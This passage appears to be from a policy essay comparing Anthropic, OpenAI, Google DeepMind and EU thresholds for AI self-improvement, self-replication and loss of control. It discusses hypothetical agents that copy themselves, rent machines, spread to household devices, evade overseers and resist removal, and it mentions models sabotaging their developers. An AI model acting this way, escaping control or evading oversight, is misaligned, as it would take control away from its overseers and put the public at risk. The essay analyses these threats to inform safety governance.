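Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set its threshold in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements that get better results from the same computing power. The company estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a factor of 2.8 and improvements after training a factor of 3, which multiply to about 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate means fitting two years of growth into one, so the threshold was 35², or roughly 1,000-fold, in a year.

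Version 3.0 set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, so version 3.1 specified the former. Doubling productivity may not double the rate of progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same scarce computers.

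In version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second case has several conditions, all of which must be met.

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.
2. That is also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
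3. Automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.
4. If the trend continued, it would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Under the second condition, Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown, because the trend might then continue at the same pace. For example, if a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress but AI tools restored it, progress would be twice as fast as without the tools but no faster than before. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

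According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic then warned in a securities filing that it might soon meet the threshold, and on 10 November 2026 it filed an amendment stating that it had. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had said that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

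The two ratings may have different consequences. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold. Read literally, this requirement would not apply to a determination about future models. The gap matters little while Anthropic invites reviews anyway, as it did with METR, but a company under more pressure could use the ambiguity to avoid a review.

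### The versions compared

| Version | What it rates | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2023, model autonomy | Model, before and after safeguards | Critical if it can replicate and survive, steal its weights or do AI research alone | No release above medium, no further development above high |
| OpenAI 2025, self-improvement | Model's effect on research | High if it equals a skilled mid-career assistant for every researcher; Critical if it fully automates AI research | High: stronger security. Critical: halt development until safeguards are specified |
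| OpenAI 2025, long-range autonomy | Model | Carries out a High threat without human direction | Report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in a tracked category |
| OpenAI 2025, replication | Model | Survives, replicates and does severe harm without using tracked capabilities | Research, and possible tracking later |
| Google DeepMind 2024, autonomy | Model | Runs and maintains copies on hardware it rents | A response plan for security and deployment |
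| Google 3.1 (2026), stealth and awareness | Model, then its propensities and safeguards | Could significantly undermine human control | Periodic risk assessment, and approval before release or high-risk internal use |
| Google 3.1 (2026), AI research | Model and its effect on Google's research | Has substantially accelerated progress, or can replace any relevant team | Safety case and stronger security |
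| Anthropic 1.0 (2023), replication | Model | Replicates and adapts autonomously | ASL-3 safeguards |
| Anthropic 2.0–2.2 (2024–25), checkpoint | Model | Does a wide range of 2–8 hour software tasks | More testing, and preparation of ASL-3 security |
| Anthropic 3.4 (2026), misalignment | Deployed systems | Heavy reliance, extensive access, and moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Public account of the risk |
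| Anthropic 3.4 (2026), AI research | Models and the company's rate of progress | Could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Ambitious security projects, logging of AI development, and outside review in some cases |

OpenAI would also consider its Critical level for self-improvement reached if a full generation of model improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, took a fifth as long as in 2024 and this pace continued for several months. All three companies therefore measure automated research partly by the speed of their own work, but none has a comparable measure for replication.

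### What the European code adds

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which the European Commission published in 2025, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication and self-improvement among the ways this could happen.

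For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and they may add other factors, such as propensity. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer always has a next warning point. The chapter does not specify what the tiers for loss of control should measure. Google could presumably use its level for stealth and situational awareness, and a company that had considered replication could meet the requirement without a tier for it. The code therefore requires developers to analyse replication but not to make release depend on it.

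The code and the company policies also influence each other. According to GovAI, frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic uses separate documents to address legal duties that go beyond its policy, so its staff may still be assessing replication even though the policy leaves it out.

### What the companies gained

The main gain is that each threshold now connects more clearly to a particular harm and its remedy. If the coding agent could greatly accelerate AI research, a rival might want to steal it, and better protection of its weights would help. If it might sabotage its developer's work, the developer needs logs and careful reviewers. OpenAI's 2023 category would have given both agents the same label, which would not have indicated which safeguard to build.

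The newer policies also focus much more on what happens before release. Google assesses high-risk internal use, OpenAI requires safeguards before it widely uses a model skilled at hacking in-house, and Anthropic wrote its misalignment threshold mainly with internal use in mind.

Anthropic's reason for demoting replication has also held up fairly well. In the tests at Fudan University, several small open models copied themselves onto a machine they could already use, although nobody would have called those models catastrophic. A policy that required expensive safeguards for this ability alone would have required them far too early. METR had also given a separate replication threshold lower priority in 2024. The critics' best reply is that Anthropic explicitly limited its reason to replication at the levels it first considered. An agent that could earn money, hide and survive a determined attempt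 to remove it would be much more dangerous, and the company never replaced the old threshold with one for such an agent.

The gain in measurability is less clear. OpenAI made measurability a condition for tracking a risk, and a company's own work produces plenty of evidence about self-improvement, but outsiders cannot easily examine that evidence. A government institute can give an agent a closed network and count its working copies, but it cannot tell from outside whether Anthropic's research is going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic had to clarify or revise the definition twice in the five months after version 3.0. A replication test is a cruder measure of danger, but two evaluators who ran it would be more likely to agree on the result.

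### Combinations that no threshold covers

A hypothetical version of the coding agent can earn money, rent machines and run copies of itself indefinitely, but it is a mediocre hacker, adds little to AI research and is bad at deceiving its overseers. OpenAI's 2023 framework would have rated it critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the rating. It would also have crossed Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold and triggered ASL-3 at Anthropic. Under the 2026 policies, it would reach none of OpenAI's tracked thresholds and none of Google's levels. At Anthropic, whether it reached a threshold would depend on how much the company relied on it.

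Defenders of the new policies can fairly doubt that an agent will ever be able to survive in the wild without first crossing another threshold, because earning money, maintaining servers and avoiding shutdown take much the same skills as hacking and software research. Recent evidence supports them, since models that can now break into networks and install copies of themselves also rate highly for hacking. But this overlap has been observed only in current models, and agents with similar general ability can differ greatly on one stage of a task. A developer who relies on the overlap should check it for each new model by running a replication test.

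A harder case is an agent whose abilities each fall just short of a threshold. Anthropic's researchers found that small models might spread across household devices such as TV boxes. Such an agent would be breaking into poorly protected machines, so it might not reach OpenAI's High level for hacking, which refers to reasonably hardened targets or to automating the discovery and use of important flaws. It would also not count as replication under OpenAI's definition, which excludes hacking. It might stay below Google's level for stealth if it could hide from the owner of a TV box but not from Google. Anthropic's threshold for misalignment would not apply if nobody relied on the agent for anything important.

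The companies could argue that an agent below every threshold can do only limited harm, however many copies exist. This is probably true on the day it escapes but less convincing a year later, because nobody could recall the copies, and someone could give them a better scaffold or train them further. Each policy has a general provision that might cover this problem. OpenAI makes a "holistic" assessment of where to focus, Google keeps looking for further kinds of risk, and Anthropic argues in its Risk Report that its analysis of threats is sufficient. Unlike thresholds, these provisions depend on somebody thinking of the combination.

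OpenAI's clause on hacking and long-range autonomy is a useful template because it sets safeguards for a specific combination of capabilities. A similar clause could require a whole-task replication test whenever a model approaches the thresholds for both hacking and evading oversight, and make one team responsible for the result.

### Thresholds without a promise to pause

Anthropic changed both what its thresholds measure and what happens when a model reaches one. Version 3.0 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts most of the stricter demands in the second group. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for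 example if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

The critics start from the commitment that GovAI recalls. They argue that a threshold is most useful when a company would rather not obey it, and that a promise that lapses when competitors are close behind will usually lapse at just that moment. Anthropic's argument is serious, since one company stopping by itself might not make the world safer. But the conditions are hard to apply, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether they hold. In November it declared the research threshold met before any current model had clearly crossed it, which shows that a company can apply such a policy strictly against itself. However, the policy also allowed the opposite judgement, and outsiders would have had little evidence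 to support an objection.
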